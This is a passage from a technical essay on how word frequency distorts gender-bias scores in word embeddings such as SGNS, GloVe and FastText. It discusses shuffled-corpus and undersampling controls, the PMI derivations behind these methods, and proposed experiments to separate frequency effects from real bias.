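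Another control tested where the false correlation came from. It used 30 random samples from books of a single year, 1999, and measured how much each word appeared to change between samples. The correlation between this change and word frequency was −0.915 with vectors of raw counts and −0.295 with vectors of PMI values (negative ones set to zero). Compressing the PMI vectors to 300 dimensions strengthened the correlation to −0.793, and word2vec gave similar results. Compression itself can therefore introduce a dependence on frequency, which is a reason to suspect embeddings more than a PMI score.

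Part of the explanation is sampling error. For two vectors x and y of length 1,

‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2 cos(x, y)

which is twice the cosine distance. If x and y come from two independent samples of the same word's contexts, their average cosine distance works out as the sum of the variances of the vector's entries. This is always above zero, even if the word's meaning is perfectly stable. Dubossarsky and colleagues proved that for count vectors it falls as the word becomes more common, because a larger sample of contexts varies less.

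The same error affects fully shuffled text. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, shuffled a corpus of 17 million tokens ten times and measured how far each word's neighbours differed from the corpus as a whole. The difference would be zero in an infinitely long shuffled corpus, but it was large for rare words in theirs because these words have too few neighbours to form a representative sample of the vocabulary.

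Sampling error makes individual bias scores unreliable, but it does not skew them toward either gender on average, so a consistent skew across thousands of words and several shuffles must have another cause.

### Gender scores in a shuffled Wikipedia

Valentini and colleagues applied the control to gender in their 2022 paper on bias metrics, after noticing that the most common words leaned male in two widely used sets of pretrained vectors. In GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and news, roughly the 3,200 most common words leaned male and the rest leaned female. In SGNS vectors trained on Google News, only about the top 100 words leaned strongly male. To test whether common words really have more male associations, the group shuffled the 2021 Wikipedia five times independently, trained new embeddings on each shuffled version and averaged each word's five scores.

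The pattern survived. With both SGNS and GloVe, target words leaned more male on average the more frequent they were, and the effect sizes were large for words that occurred about 10,000 times or more. Only about 11,800 of the 222,144 words in the vocabulary are that common, but they probably include most of the everyday words that a study of stereotypes would score. Rare words leaned female with GloVe and slightly male with SGNS. Since the text was meaningless, these leanings can't reflect what Wikipedia's editors wrote about women or men.

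The direction of the lean is a firmer result than its size, because averaging over five shuffles may have inflated the effect sizes described as "large". Valentini and colleagues define the effect size of a frequency group as its mean score divided by the standard deviation of its words' scores. In shuffled text, words of equal frequency differ only by chance, and averaging five shuffles cancels much of this variation. The standard deviation could shrink by a factor of up to √5, or about 2.2, while the mean stayed the same. An effect size of 0.4 in a single shuffle, which most researchers would call small to medium, could then become 0.9, which they would call large.

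The word "hers" alone could also make common words lean male. It is by far the rarest of the 16 gender words, eight on each side, and common words in shuffled text may be similar to other common words but not to rarer ones. Suppose a common target word had a cosine of 0.6 with 15 of the gender words and 0.2 with "hers". The female mean would be 0.55, the male mean 0.60 and the score −0.05, even if "he" and "she" were equally common. This would still be a frequency effect, but it would depend on an odd choice of word rather than on the general male majority in Wikipedia. Repeating the analysis without "hers" would show how much it contributes.

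The PMI score did better, staying roughly flat across frequencies in the shuffled corpora. It still had a slight male skew, even though its true value there is zero. Sampling error can explain some of this among rare words. A word with 100 occurrences should have about ten co-occurrences with the eight female words and 29 with the male ones. The logarithm of a noisy count is too low on average, and more so when the count is small, so the female side is pulled down more. But this distortion should almost vanish for common words, which also had the skew, so there must be another cause.

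### Similarity between common and rare words

A bias score is a difference between two similarities, so Valentini and colleagues also examined similarity itself in the 2023 paper that contains the expanded undersampling test. They grouped the vocabulary by frequency, drew 500 random word pairs for every combination of groups, and calculated the mean cosine for each combination. One cell of the resulting grid might hold the mean for pairs of very common words, and another the mean for pairs of one common and one rare word.

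In the original Wikipedia, SGNS, GloVe and FastText all gave the highest similarities to pairs of very common words. GloVe also gave moderate to high similarities to pairs of about equal frequency, whether common or rare, and low similarities to pairs of very different frequency. The grids were still uneven in a shuffled Wikipedia, where every cell should have had the same value. With all three methods, words that occurred around 10,000 times or more were very similar to each other. Similarity fell off in other parts of the grid, in ways that varied by method. Four more shuffles produced the same pattern.

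Unlike the earlier experiment, this one includes FastText and doesn't depend on a list of gender words. It also tests whether the effect occurs beyond the default settings, the only ones used in the 2022 paper. Valentini and colleagues varied the window size (2, 5 or 10 tokens) and whether to add each word's neighbour vector to its main vector, which makes six versions of GloVe. For SGNS and FastText, they also varied the number of negative samples (1, 5 or 15) and the exponent used to draw them (0.75 or 1), which makes 36 versions of each. They trained all 78 versions on shuffled text.

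To compare 78 grids they reduced each one to a single number, the root mean squared error (RMSE):

RMSE = √[ mean over cells of (cell value − overall mean)² ]

In a four-cell grid with values of 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, the mean is 0.3. The squared deviations are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, which average 0.03, so the RMSE is 0.17. A grid whose cells all have the same value has an RMSE of zero.

Chance makes any real grid slightly uneven, so this measure needed a baseline. The group randomly shuffled the similarity values among all the word pairs, which breaks any link with frequency. Each cell then averages 500 arbitrary values and ends up close to the overall mean. For example, if the individual cosines had a standard deviation of 0.1, a cell's average would typically differ from the overall mean by less than 0.005. The actual RMSE was far above this baseline in all 78 settings, so choosing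 a different value for any of these options doesn't remove the frequency effect.

Valentini and colleagues also report a regression in which no setting made a significant difference to the RMSE for cosine similarity. This is less convincing, because the regression has 156 observations, twice the number of settings. If half of these are baseline values, they would dilute any real difference between settings. The experiment also left out some options that might matter, such as word2vec's subsampling of common words, the length of the vectors and the number of passes through the corpus. And it measured similarity between random words, so nobody has yet shown how gender scores respond to different settings in shuffled text.

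The last check replaced the cosine with Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between the tips of two vectors. Similarity still depended heavily on frequency, so the cosine formula is not the only cause. However, Euclidean distance was not a promising alternative, because it also depends on the lengths of the vectors, which vary with word frequency. Adding the neighbour vectors made the Euclidean results much more uneven, raising the RMSE by about 0.25, but barely changed the cosine results.

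### What each test leaves open

The shuffled corpora show that frequency alone can produce a gender score, but not how much of the score in real text comes from frequency, because shuffling removes real language along with gender stereotypes. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in epidemiology, a good negative control lacks the supposed cause but keeps the other sources of error. Shuffled text may not keep the frequency effect at its normal strength, because differences in frequency have more influence on the vectors when there are no real contexts to learn. Valentini and colleagues found that the main directions of variation among SGNS vectors followed word frequency in the original Wikipedia, and more clearly after shuffling.

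The difference between a word's score in real text and its score in shuffled text therefore shouldn't be treated as true bias. Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues (2019), in *Time-Out*, used a similar subtraction to measure meaning change, but their control only mixed up the decades. The gap between genuine and mixed text was 0.033 for SGNS vectors trained separately on each decade and 0.059 for a method that trains all decades together, and they took the larger gap as a sign of less noise. The subtraction is reasonable there because each mixed decade still consists of ordinary English.

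The choice of control can greatly change a result. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports an overlap of 0.698 between the main directions in different families of language models. A control with shuffled words had an overlap of 0.025, so almost all of the overlap looked genuine. A closer control, which randomised the directions in which words were displaced but kept the distances, had an overlap of 0.636, which left a genuine effect of about 0.06.

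With a close enough control, researchers can estimate how much of a finding is an artefact. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined Liu's earlier finding that conservatives' comments on Reddit had become more alike after late 2022, while liberals' comments had changed much less. They replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any user and any month. The substitutes reproduced 81% of the difference between conservatives and liberals, which implies that the embeddings had mostly reflected changes in comment length. There is no equally close control for gender scores in Wikipedia.

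Undersampling shows that the effect occurs in real language, but deleting sentences changes more than the frequency of one pronoun. Those other changes could explain the undersampling result, and the shuffling result may apply only to nonsense text. Neither objection explains why, in both tests, common words lean towards the more common gender with SGNS and GloVe, and rare words lean towards the rarer gender with GloVe. In an intermediate case, Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, scattered a meaningless token at random through otherwise real text, and the token's vector still changed direction with its frequency.

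The agreement between the shuffling and undersampling tests is good evidence that unequal numbers of male and female words distort the scores of common words in SGNS and GloVe. The evidence for FastText is weaker. Its similarity grid was uneven in shuffled text, but the group didn't publish its gender scores for that text, and its undersampling results did not reverse when the group undersampled "she". The same group also ran both tests on the same encyclopedia.

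### Shuffling an undersampled corpus

Neither test alone separates the effect of frequency from the effects of everything else that deletion changes, but combining them could. Researchers would take the four corpora from the undersampling test, shuffle each one and retrain the embeddings. Shuffling destroys the information about how people use "he", so the deletions can't remove any of it. Each round of shuffling would require twelve embeddings, as many as the original test.

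If the scores of common words moved from male to female as "he" became rarer, the change in word counts would be enough to explain the direction of the undersampling result. If they barely moved, the deleted sentences would be a more likely cause. The size of the shift would be harder to interpret because shuffling may exaggerate it.

A fifth corpus with equal numbers of "he" and "she" would be a useful addition. After shuffling, the two pronouns would be interchangeable in SGNS and GloVe, so the average score over repeated shuffles would have to be zero, and any other result would point to a mistake in the procedure. FastText also uses spelling, so its average could differ from zero. That difference would measure how much the letters of "he" and "she" contribute, and might help explain why FastText behaved differently when "she" became the rare word.

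## How does a word's frequency get into its vector?

Word counts can skew a gender score even in shuffled text, which has no meaning. The formulas behind SGNS and GloVe suggest how. In SGNS, a word's own count cancels out of the ideal solution, so the effect must come from actual training falling short of that solution. In GloVe, the count can affect the ideal solution itself.

### What SGNS training maximises

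For every co-occurrence of a word w with a neighbour c, SGNS adjusts the vectors to increase

log σ(w · c) + k · E[log σ(−w · c′)]

Here w is the word's centre vector, c is the neighbour vector of the word beside it, and k is the number of negative samples. Each negative sample is a randomly drawn word with neighbour vector c′, and E is the average over such draws. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts a dot product into a probability between 0 and 1. The first term grows as the dot product of the real pair rises, and the second grows as the dot products with random words fall. Mikolov and colleagues recommend 5 to 20 negative samples for small corpora and say that 2 to 5 can be enough for large ones.

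Word frequency seems to be everywhere in this procedure, since common words come up more often both as real neighbours and as negative samples. But Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that these influences balance. They collected all the terms in the corpus that involve one particular pair. With x for the dot product w · c, these are

#(w,c) · log σ(x) + k · [#(w) #(c) / |D|] · log σ(−x)

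The symbol #(w,c) stands for the number of times the two words co-occur, #(w) and #(c) for the number of co-occurrences that involve each word, and |D| for the number of co-occurrences in the whole corpus. The expression in square brackets is the number of times the pair would co-occur by chance. The expression is largest where its derivative is zero:

#(w,c) · σ(−x) = k · [#(w) #(c) / |D|] · σ(x)

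Since σ(x) / σ(−x) = eˣ, the solution is

x = log [ #(w,c) |D| / (#(w) #(c)) ] − log k = PMI(w,c) − log k

The ideal dot product is therefore the pair's PMI minus a constant, log k. Suppose "war" and "he" co-occur 1,000 times, compared with 250 expected by chance, and k is 5. The ideal dot product is log 4 − log 5, or −0.22. Deleting half the sentences with "he" leaves about 500 co-occurrences, compared with about 125 expected by chance, so the ideal is still −0.22. By this result, undersampling should hardly affect SGNS.

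### Why the cancellation is incomplete

The derivation assumes that each dot product can take its ideal value regardless of the others, which requires very long vectors. Levy and Goldberg's Wikipedia vocabulary had 189,533 words, or about 36 billion pairs. With 300 dimensions, the two sets of vectors contain only 114 million numbers to reproduce the values for all those pairs. With five negative samples, SGNS's objective in their tests was 39% away from its optimum with 100 dimensions, 36% away with 500 and 7% away with 1,000.

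Training therefore has to compromise, and frequency affects the compromise. *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings* (2024) describes SGNS as approximately minimising

Σ g(#(w,c)) · [PMI(w,c) − log k − w · c]²

where g is a weight that grows with the number of co-occurrences. Frequency has cancelled out of the target but not out of the weight. When "he" is common, the neighbour vectors, which all words share, have to fit its co-occurrences well. When "he" is rare, errors in its row of the table cost little.

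The compromise still doesn't explain why the vector for "he" itself should change. All the terms that contain the centre vector of a word w add up to

#(w) · Σ [ P(c | w) · log σ(w · c) + k · P(c) · log σ(−w · c) ]

where the sum runs over all neighbours c, P(c | w) is the share of w's neighbours that are c, and P(c) is the probability of drawing c as a negative sample. The count #(w) multiplies the whole sum, so it has no influence on which vector makes the sum largest. If the neighbour vectors stayed the same, the best vector for "he" would be the same at 10,000 occurrences as at 11.8 million. This is true however short the vectors are.

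The sample of contexts can change. A word that appears near "he" 500 times in the full Wikipedia should appear near it 0.4 times on average after the third cut, and there is about a two in three chance that it won't appear near "he" at all. Its PMI with "he" is then minus infinity, and training will keep pushing their dot product down.

Training may also stop before the vector reaches its best position. Gensim starts each centre vector at random values and each neighbour vector at zero, and every co-occurrence moves them a little. With a maximum window of 10 and five passes, each occurrence of a word contributes up to about 55 word pairs. "He" would get at most 550,000 pairs at 10,000 occurrences, but a word at the minimum count of 100 would get at most 5,500.

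The 3/4 exponent for negative samples is a less likely cause. It adds a quarter of the logarithm of a neighbour's count to the ideal dot product, so cutting "he" from 11.8 million occurrences to 10,000 lowers every word's ideal dot product with the neighbour vector of "he" by about 1.8. But the drop is the same for "war" as for "nurse", and the shuffled corpora showed a frequency effect even with an exponent of 1, which removes this term.

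The PMI result applies to the dot product of a centre vector and a neighbour vector, whereas a bias score compares centre vectors with each other. Levy and Goldberg say they know of no formal proof that SGNS maximises the dot products of similar words. Even a perfect fit to the PMI table would not determine the cosines between centre vectors. Doubling the first entry of every centre vector and halving the first entry of every neighbour vector would keep all the dot products between the two sets the same, but it would change the cosines among the centre vectors.

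### GloVe's constants and weights

GloVe's training minimises the loss

J = Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) · (wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

The sum runs over all pairs of words i and j. Xᵢⱼ is the number of times word j appears near word i, wᵢ is the main vector of word i, and w̃ⱼ is the neighbour vector of word j. The constants bᵢ and b̃ⱼ, one for each word in each role, are usually called bias terms, but they are unrelated to social bias. The weight f(X) is (X/100)^(3/4) for counts below 100 and 1 for counts of 100 or more. Pennington and colleagues chose the exponent 3/4 because it worked slightly better than an exponent of 1.

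The constants give GloVe a way to keep frequency out of the vectors. Pennington and colleagues first derived the equation

wᵢ · w̃ⱼ = log Xᵢⱼ − log Xᵢ

where Xᵢ is the total number of neighbours of word i. Since log Xᵢ is the same for every neighbour, they replaced it with the adjustable constant bᵢ. If "he" becomes 1,180 times rarer, its constant can fall by log 1,180, or about 7.1, and its vector can stay where it was. *Why So Down?* (2019), a study of PMI in word vectors, cites earlier work in which GloVe's constants correlated strongly with the logarithms of word counts. This suggests that GloVe, too, approximates a form of PMI.

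Even with a strong correlation, the constants may not absorb all of the frequency. If every neighbour vector had a first entry close to 1, adding 0.5 to the first entry of a word's vector would have almost the same effect on the loss as adding 0.5 to the word's constant. Training adjusts both at once, so it could leave part of the log count in the vector.

Frequency also affects a word's GloVe vector through the weights. For example, one word might appear near "he" 118,000 times in the full Wikipedia and another 1,180 times, ignoring the discount that GloVe applies to more distant neighbours. Both pairs have a weight of 1, so they matter equally for the position of "he". After the third cut, the expected counts are about 100 and 1 and the weights are about 1 and 0.03, so the first pair matters about 32 times as much as the second. In SGNS, by contrast, the weights of all the pairs involving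 "he" shrink by about the same factor.

GloVe also gives no weight to pairs that never co-occur, which make up 75–95% of the table. A pair with an expected count of 0.1, for example, usually drops out of the loss. If it co-occurs once by chance, its log count is 0, although the log of its expected count is −2.3. GloVe will therefore overestimate how strongly a rare word is associated with its unlikely neighbours. Because of the weights and the missing pairs, the best GloVe vector for "he" can depend on how common "he" is, even with unlimited training.

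### What subsampling does to "he" and "she"

Word2vec's subsampling reduces the imbalance between common and rare words before SGNS trains on them. In the published version, the probability of skipping an occurrence of a word is

1 − √(t / f)

where f is the word's share of all tokens and t is a threshold, typically around 0.00001. Mikolov and colleagues argued that seeing "France" near "Paris" is informative but seeing it near "the" is not, and that the vectors of common words hardly change after several million examples. In their tests with five negative samples, subsampling cut training time from 38 minutes to 14.

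Gensim uses a slightly different formula, in which the probability of keeping an occurrence is

(√(f / t) + 1) · (t / f)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With the default threshold of 0.001, which Valentini and colleagues probably used, f / t is 9.85 for "he" in a corpus of 1.2 billion tokens, and the probability of keeping an occurrence is (3.14 + 1) / 9.85, or 42%. For "she", f / t is 2.93 and the probability is 93%. SGNS would therefore train on about 5.0 million occurrences of "he" and 3.3 million of "she" in each pass, and the ratio between them would fall from 3.4 to about 1.5. The published formula with the same threshold would keep 32% and 58%, for a ratio of 1.8.

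After the first cut, SGNS would no longer skip any occurrences of "he", so the cut would make "he" five times rarer for SGNS but almost 12 times rarer for GloVe, which doesn't skip tokens. This may be one reason GloVe reacted more strongly, but it can't explain why rare target words moved in the opposite direction. Almost all target words are also too rare for subsampling to skip, because Gensim's formula only skips words that occur more than about 3.1 million times in a corpus of this size.

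Subsampling does not remove the pronouns' imbalance from the negative samples, because Gensim draws these according to the original counts. It also makes results less repeatable. Hellrich, Kampe and Hahn (2018), in *The Influence of Down-Sampling Strategies on SVD Word Embedding Stability*, trained ten embeddings per method on the same Wikipedia text and compared the ten nearest neighbours of the 1,000 most common words. Compressed PMI vectors had identical neighbours every time when the program gave less weight to common words and distant context words, but the overlap fell to 0.71 when it skipped them at random. The overlap was 0.49 for SGNS, which also skips at random, and 0.67 for GloVe.

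### Frequency as a direction in the vector space

Using principal component analysis, Valentini and colleagues found that the main directions of variation among SGNS vectors follow word frequency in both real and shuffled text. They took 100 words from each frequency range and scaled every vector to length 1 so that differences in length could not affect the result. Sampling equally from each range somewhat exaggerates the importance of frequency, because very common words make up a far larger share of the sample than of the vocabulary.

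The group also compared similarities after each pass through the shuffled text. After the first pass, rare words were relatively similar to each other. Frequency became more prominent with training, and by the last pass the vectors varied most along the direction of frequency. Valentini and colleagues suggest that the rare words were similar at first because their vectors had hardly moved from their starting values. This explanation seems incomplete, because random vectors in 300 dimensions are not similar to each other; their cosines are typically within about 0.06 of zero. More likely, the first updates had pushed all the vectors in a common direction.

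Such a direction could come from the PMI result. In shuffled text, every true PMI value is zero, so with five negative samples and an exponent of 1 the ideal dot product is −log 5, or about −1.6, for every pair. The simplest way to achieve this is for all centre vectors to point one way and all neighbour vectors the opposite way. Mimno and Thompson (2017), in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*, found much the same arrangement in SGNS. The word vectors occupied a narrow cone opposite the neighbour vectors, and the cone's width depended on the ratio of real to negative examples. They did not find this arrangement to be inherent in related methods.

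In shuffled text, a common word's vector can come close to the shared direction because the chance variations in its many contexts average out. A rare word has only a few contexts, and training fits their chance variations as if they were meaningful. Rare words' vectors should therefore vary more. Valentini and colleagues did find them more spread out and less similar to each other, and also attribute this to noisier co-occurrences.

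However, the shared direction can't be the full explanation. With one negative sample and an exponent of 1, the ideal dot product in shuffled text is zero, so the vectors don't need a common direction. Valentini and colleagues tested this combination, and similarity still depended on frequency.

### From similarity to bias scores

The different similarity patterns of SGNS and GloVe are enough to explain why undersampling "he" affected their bias scores differently. In a simplified example, each word's vector has a meaning part of length 1, at right angles to every other word's meaning part, and one extra entry for frequency. In the SGNS version, this entry is 1 for common words and 0 for rare ones, so common words resemble each other and rare words resemble no other words. In the GloVe version, it is 1 for common words and −1 for rare ones, so rare words resemble each other too. Both "he"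 and "she" start out common, and undersampling makes only "he" rare.

| Version | Target word | Score when "he" is common | Score when "he" is rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGNS | Common | 0 | +0.5 |
| SGNS | Rare | 0 | 0 |
| GloVe | Common | 0 | +1 |
| GloVe | Rare | 0 | −1 |

These changes go in the same directions as those Valentini and colleagues observed. Their sizes are arbitrary, and the example connects the bias scores to the similarity patterns but doesn't explain the patterns. For SGNS, scattered rare words are a plausible cause. For GloVe, log counts that leaked into the vectors could cause them if the constants settled near an average value, but this is more speculative. FastText fits neither version, since its scores rose in every frequency group when "he" became rare.

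### Relabelling a word instead of deleting it

Undersampling changes the corpus, so it can't show how a vector depends on frequency when everything else stays the same. Wilson and Schakel had already avoided this problem in 2015. They used a 482-million-word Wikipedia corpus that excluded pages with fewer than 20 views a month. They randomly picked eight words that occurred at least 10,000 times, ranging from "lawsuit" (11,565 occurrences) to "response" (69,511), and added "the" (38 million).

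They then relabelled every occurrence of these words at random. An occurrence of "cat", for example, would become CAT_1 with a probability of about one half, CAT_2 with a probability of one quarter, CAT_3 with a probability of one eighth, and so on. This produced a family of pseudowords, each about half as common as the one before. Because the labels were random, all members of a family had approximately the same contexts and differed only in frequency. Wilson and Schakel ignored pseudowords with fewer than 128 occurrences, so "protestant" had six usable versions and "the" had 18.

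The embedding used CBOW, the version of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours. It had 100 dimensions and was trained for ten passes through the corpus, with subsampling switched off to make the influence of frequency easier to see. If frequency didn't matter, all the vectors in a family would have pointed in about the same direction, but their direction changed steadily with frequency. The rarer a version of "the" was, the less similar its vector was to that of THE_1 and the more similar it was to that of THE_18. The other real words showed the same trend over shorter ranges. The vectors also grew longer roughly linearly as frequency rose, though the relationship differed from word to word, but only the change in direction could affect a bias score.

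For comparison, Wilson and Schakel also split VOID, the meaningless token they had scattered through the text, which made up 0.5% of all tokens. The directions of VOID_1 to VOID_6 also changed smoothly, but VOID_7 to VOID_13 were roughly at right angles to each other, as random vectors would be. Wilson and Schakel concluded that these rarer versions had too few examples to establish their proper direction, and excluded them. Their frequencies put the boundary between about 38,000 and 19,000 occurrences. VOID needs so many because it appears in every kind of context, and a small sample can't cover them all.

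A second experiment kept frequency constant and varied the contexts. Wilson and Schakel split each of eight other words into seven equally common pseudowords and added random occurrences, so that the share of meaningless contexts rose in equal steps from zero to 100%. The vectors changed direction only moderately until the share reached 100%, when they became almost perpendicular to the original. A word's vector can evidently keep much of its direction despite many irrelevant contexts, as long as some genuine ones remain.

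Relabelling isolates frequency better than deletion does. It removes no sentences, so "his", "war" and every other unselected word keep all their occurrences. The versions of a word are also in the same embedding, so differences between training runs can't explain why they differ. However, other words now have CAT_1 and CAT_2 as neighbours instead of "cat". This effect is negligible for a word like "lawsuit", but "the" makes up 8% of the corpus, so splitting it changes the neighbours of almost every word.

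The experiment's main limitation is that it included no bias scores. A vector can drift without changing a score, for example if its cosine with each target word stays the same. Wilson and Schakel also tested few words, and they left skip-gram and GloVe for others to try. The method would work well for gender scores. Splitting the 11.8 million occurrences of "he" in the 2021 Wikipedia would give versions from HE_1, with 5.9 million, to HE_10, with about 11,500. Researchers could then score "war" against "she" and each version of "he" in a single embedding. This would cover almost the same range of frequencies as the undersampling test without deleting anything.

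### Encoded frequency or too little training?

There are two ways to interpret the drift. The method may encode frequency, in which case a rare word's vector would keep its different direction however long training continued. Or rare words may be undertrained, in which case more training or more text would move their vectors towards those of common words with similar contexts.

Wilson and Schakel favour the first interpretation. They argue that direction varies with frequency independently of a word's contexts, and their results do rule out random error as the main cause. THE_17 and THE_18 have only about 290 and 145 occurrences and share none, yet their vectors resembled each other more than either resembled the vector of THE_1. If too little data had left their directions to chance, the two vectors would have been unrelated, like those of the rarer versions of VOID.

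Undertraining can be systematic, though. If the first updates push all vectors in a common direction and later ones separate them by meaning, a rare word will stop earlier on the same path. Its direction would then change smoothly with frequency, and its vector would be shorter, as Wilson and Schakel observed. The mathematics of SGNS also supports this interpretation, because a word's count does not affect its best vector once the neighbour vectors are fixed. The same reasoning applies to the CBOW vectors in the pseudoword experiment. With perfect training and enough text, CAT_1 and CAT_6 should have had the same vector.

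In the shuffled corpus, frequency became more prominent with each pass, which is evidence against the simplest version of undertraining, in which rare words just need more passes. But this is expected if rare words have too few contexts rather than too few updates, because each further pass fits the same few accidental neighbours more closely. In that case, only more text would help.

A direct test would train the same pseudowords for 10, 50 and 100 passes, then repeat the training on a much larger corpus. If extra passes brought the versions of a word together, the cause would be too few updates. If only the larger corpus did, the cause would be too few contexts. If the versions stayed apart in both cases, that would be strong evidence that the method encodes frequency. That outcome is more likely with GloVe, because extra passes can't restore word pairs missing from its co-occurrence table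 or equalize the weights.

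## What else changes when sentences are deleted?

Deleting sentences at random leaves the typical neighbours of "he" as they were, but it changes the neighbours of "she" and of the target word, whose vectors are also used to calculate the bias score. Valentini and colleagues write that bias scores can shift "even if the underlying distribution of co-occurrences remains constant", but the distribution remains constant only for "he". Some of the shift could therefore come from the changed contexts of the other words and not from the lower frequency of "he".

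### Which proportions stay the same

Suppose an invented word x occurs 10,000 times in the full Wikipedia, including 4,000 times near "he". "He" occurs 11.8 million times, so x appears near 3.4 of every 10,000 mentions. The third cut leaves 10,000 mentions of "he", and x should appear near 3.4 of them, so P(x | he) stays the same. But the cut also removes nearly all of the 4,000 sentences in which x appeared near "he", leaving about 6,000 occurrences of x, only 3.4 of them near "he". The probability of finding "he" near x, P(he | x), falls from 40% to about 0.06%.

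In general, if a share r of the sentences with "he" survives and x loses a share s of its occurrences, the expected values after the deletion are

P(x | he) = r · #(x,he) / (r · #(he)) = #(x,he) / #(he)

P(he | x) = r · #(x,he) / ((1 − s) · #(x))

where # stands for a count in the full corpus. The r cancels in P(x | he) but not in P(he | x).

Epidemiologists rely on the same cancellation in case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with a sample of people who don't. Kerr, Greenland and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and reporting odds ratios as rate-ratio estimates in case-control studies*, explain that such a sample gives the right odds ratio as long as the selection of healthy people doesn't depend on whether they were exposed to the suspected cause. But the share of participants who are ill doesn't measure how common the disease is, because it depends on how many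 healthy people the researchers recruited. In the undersampling test, mentions of "he" correspond to the healthy people, and having x nearby corresponds to exposure. P(he | x) likewise depends on how many mentions of "he" the researchers kept.

One could object that the corpus really has become more female. After the third cut, "she" is far more common than "he" near almost every word, so perhaps "war" ought to lean female. A definition of bias based on P(she | x) and P(he | x) would be reasonable, and it would resemble the statistic that researchers often compare with bias scores, women's share of an occupation. However,

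log [P(she | x) / P(he | x)] = log [P(x | she) / P(x | he)] + log [P(she) / P(he)]

The middle term is the PMI-based bias score, and the last term is the same for every word. The third cut raises the last term by about 7, so a metric that followed this definition would move all target words towards female by about the same amount and leave their order almost unchanged. GloVe and SGNS don't fit this pattern, because GloVe moved rare words towards male and SGNS left them roughly where they were. FastText fits better because it moved every frequency group towards female, but its scores did not reverse when "she" became the rare pronoun.

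### How PMI responds to the deletion

PMI(x, he) compares P(x | he) with P(x), the share of x in the whole corpus. If the deletion removes a share d of all tokens, P(x) changes by a factor of (1 − s) / (1 − d). P(x | he) stays the same, so the expected change in PMI(x, he) is

log [(1 − d) / (1 − s)]

With the invented values d = 0.12 and s = 0.40, the change is log (0.88 / 0.60), or 0.38. The association between x and "he" becomes 1.47 times as strong relative to chance, even though the deletion removed sentences in which they appeared together, because x is now rarer overall but just as common around the remaining mentions of "he". If a word loses less than the average share, its PMI with "he" falls; with s = 0.05, for example, the change is −0.08. The ideal dot product in SGNS is the PMI minus a constant, so it shifts by the same amounts.

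The PMI-based bias score is less exposed to this problem, because it does not depend on P(x). With P(x | he) also constant, the score can only change through P(x | she), and that changes only because some of the deleted sentences contain "she" as well. If "she" loses a share u of its mentions, and x loses a share v of its co-occurrences with "she", the expected change in the score is

log [(1 − v) / (1 − u)]

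"She" loses 6 or 7% of its mentions. If x never appears near "she" in a sentence that also contains "he", then v is zero and x's score rises by −log 0.93, or about 0.07. Apart from chance, no word's score should rise by more than that, but a score could fall by more. For example, if "husband" lost 20% of its co-occurrences with "she", its score would drop by 0.15.

### PMI as a control

These properties make the PMI-based score a useful control for the undersampling test, but Valentini and colleagues do not report it for the undersampled corpora. They had already calculated it for the original and shuffled Wikipedia in their paper on gender bias metrics. Calculating it requires only co-occurrence counts, which GloVe collects anyway.

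If the PMI scores stayed nearly flat while the embedding scores moved, changes in direct co-occurrence could not explain the movement. If the PMI scores moved as well, the sampling would probably be faulty. Even if the PMI scores stayed flat, the deletion could still have changed which other words appear near both "war" and "she", which PMI does not measure.

The control also becomes noisy when "he" is rare. In their 2021 paper on PMI, Valentini and colleagues approximate the standard error of the score as

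√[ 1/#(x,she) + 1/#(x,he) ]

For a word that appears near one in every 1,000 mentions of each pronoun, the standard error is about 0.02 in the full Wikipedia. It rises to 0.32 after the third cut, which leaves only ten co-occurrences with "he". The 95% confidence interval then extends 0.62 in each direction, or nearly a factor of two in the underlying ratio.

The problem is worse for rarer words, because many of them will have no co-occurrences with "he" left after the third cut. The group handles zero counts with a smoothing constant of 0.01. If the program adds this constant to each count, a word with an expected count of 0.4 and an actual count of zero will score about 3.7 too high, a spurious lean towards female. Averaging the scores of many rare words would not remove this lean. It would be better to add up the co-occurrences of all the words in a frequency group, then calculate one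 score from the totals. With 200 such words, the expected total would be about 80 and the standard error about 0.11.

### The other words in the deleted sentences

"He" often shares a sentence with "his" or "him", which occur 9.6 million and 1.8 million times in the full Wikipedia. Valentini and colleagues do not report how many of these each cut removes. A target word could move away from "he" because it has lost "his" as a neighbour rather than because "he" is rarer. An easy control would be to score the same target words with "man" and "woman" in the embeddings the group has already trained. The cuts change the frequencies of these two words much less than that of "he". If the man–woman scores shifted as much as the he–she scores, the frequency of "he" would be an unlikely cause.

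The deletions remove sentences that mention both a woman and a man, so the remaining sentences with "she" are probably less often about marriages and families. Keeping these mixed sentences would not solve the problem. They contain roughly 200,000 mentions of "he", so the researchers could not reduce the count to 100,000 or 10,000 without deleting some of them. After the first cut, about a fifth of the remaining mentions of "he" would be in mixed sentences, compared with about 2% originally, and P(x | he) would no longer be constant. A better control is to remove all mixed sentences from every corpus, including the full one, before starting. Later cuts would then remove no sentences with "she", and the expected PMI-based bias score would be exactly constant.

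The cuts also remove a lot of biographical text, which changes the mix of topics in the corpus. *First Women, Second Sex* (Graells-Garrido, Lalmas and Menczer, 2015) reports the subject's gender for 893,380 biographies in the English Wikipedia of 2014, of which only 15.5% were about women. The share was 25% for artists, 9% for athletes, 1.7% for military people and 0.6% for sports managers. Athletes made up about a fifth of these biographies. Deleting sentences with "he" should therefore remove a lot of text about sport and military careers. "War" would still occur in articles about battles and treaties, but less often in biographies of soldiers.

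A change of topic can easily look like a difference between genders. Field, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Controlled Analyses of Social Biases in Wikipedia Bios*, note that the words most over-represented on men's pages include "footballer", "baseball" and "league". They attribute this to there being more male athletes, rather than to editors omitting women's football achievements. To separate gender from occupation, they paired each woman's biography with the man's biography that had the most similar Wikipedia categories. They gave rare categories such as "American short story writers" more weight than common ones such as "Living people", and discarded pairs with fewer than two categories in common.

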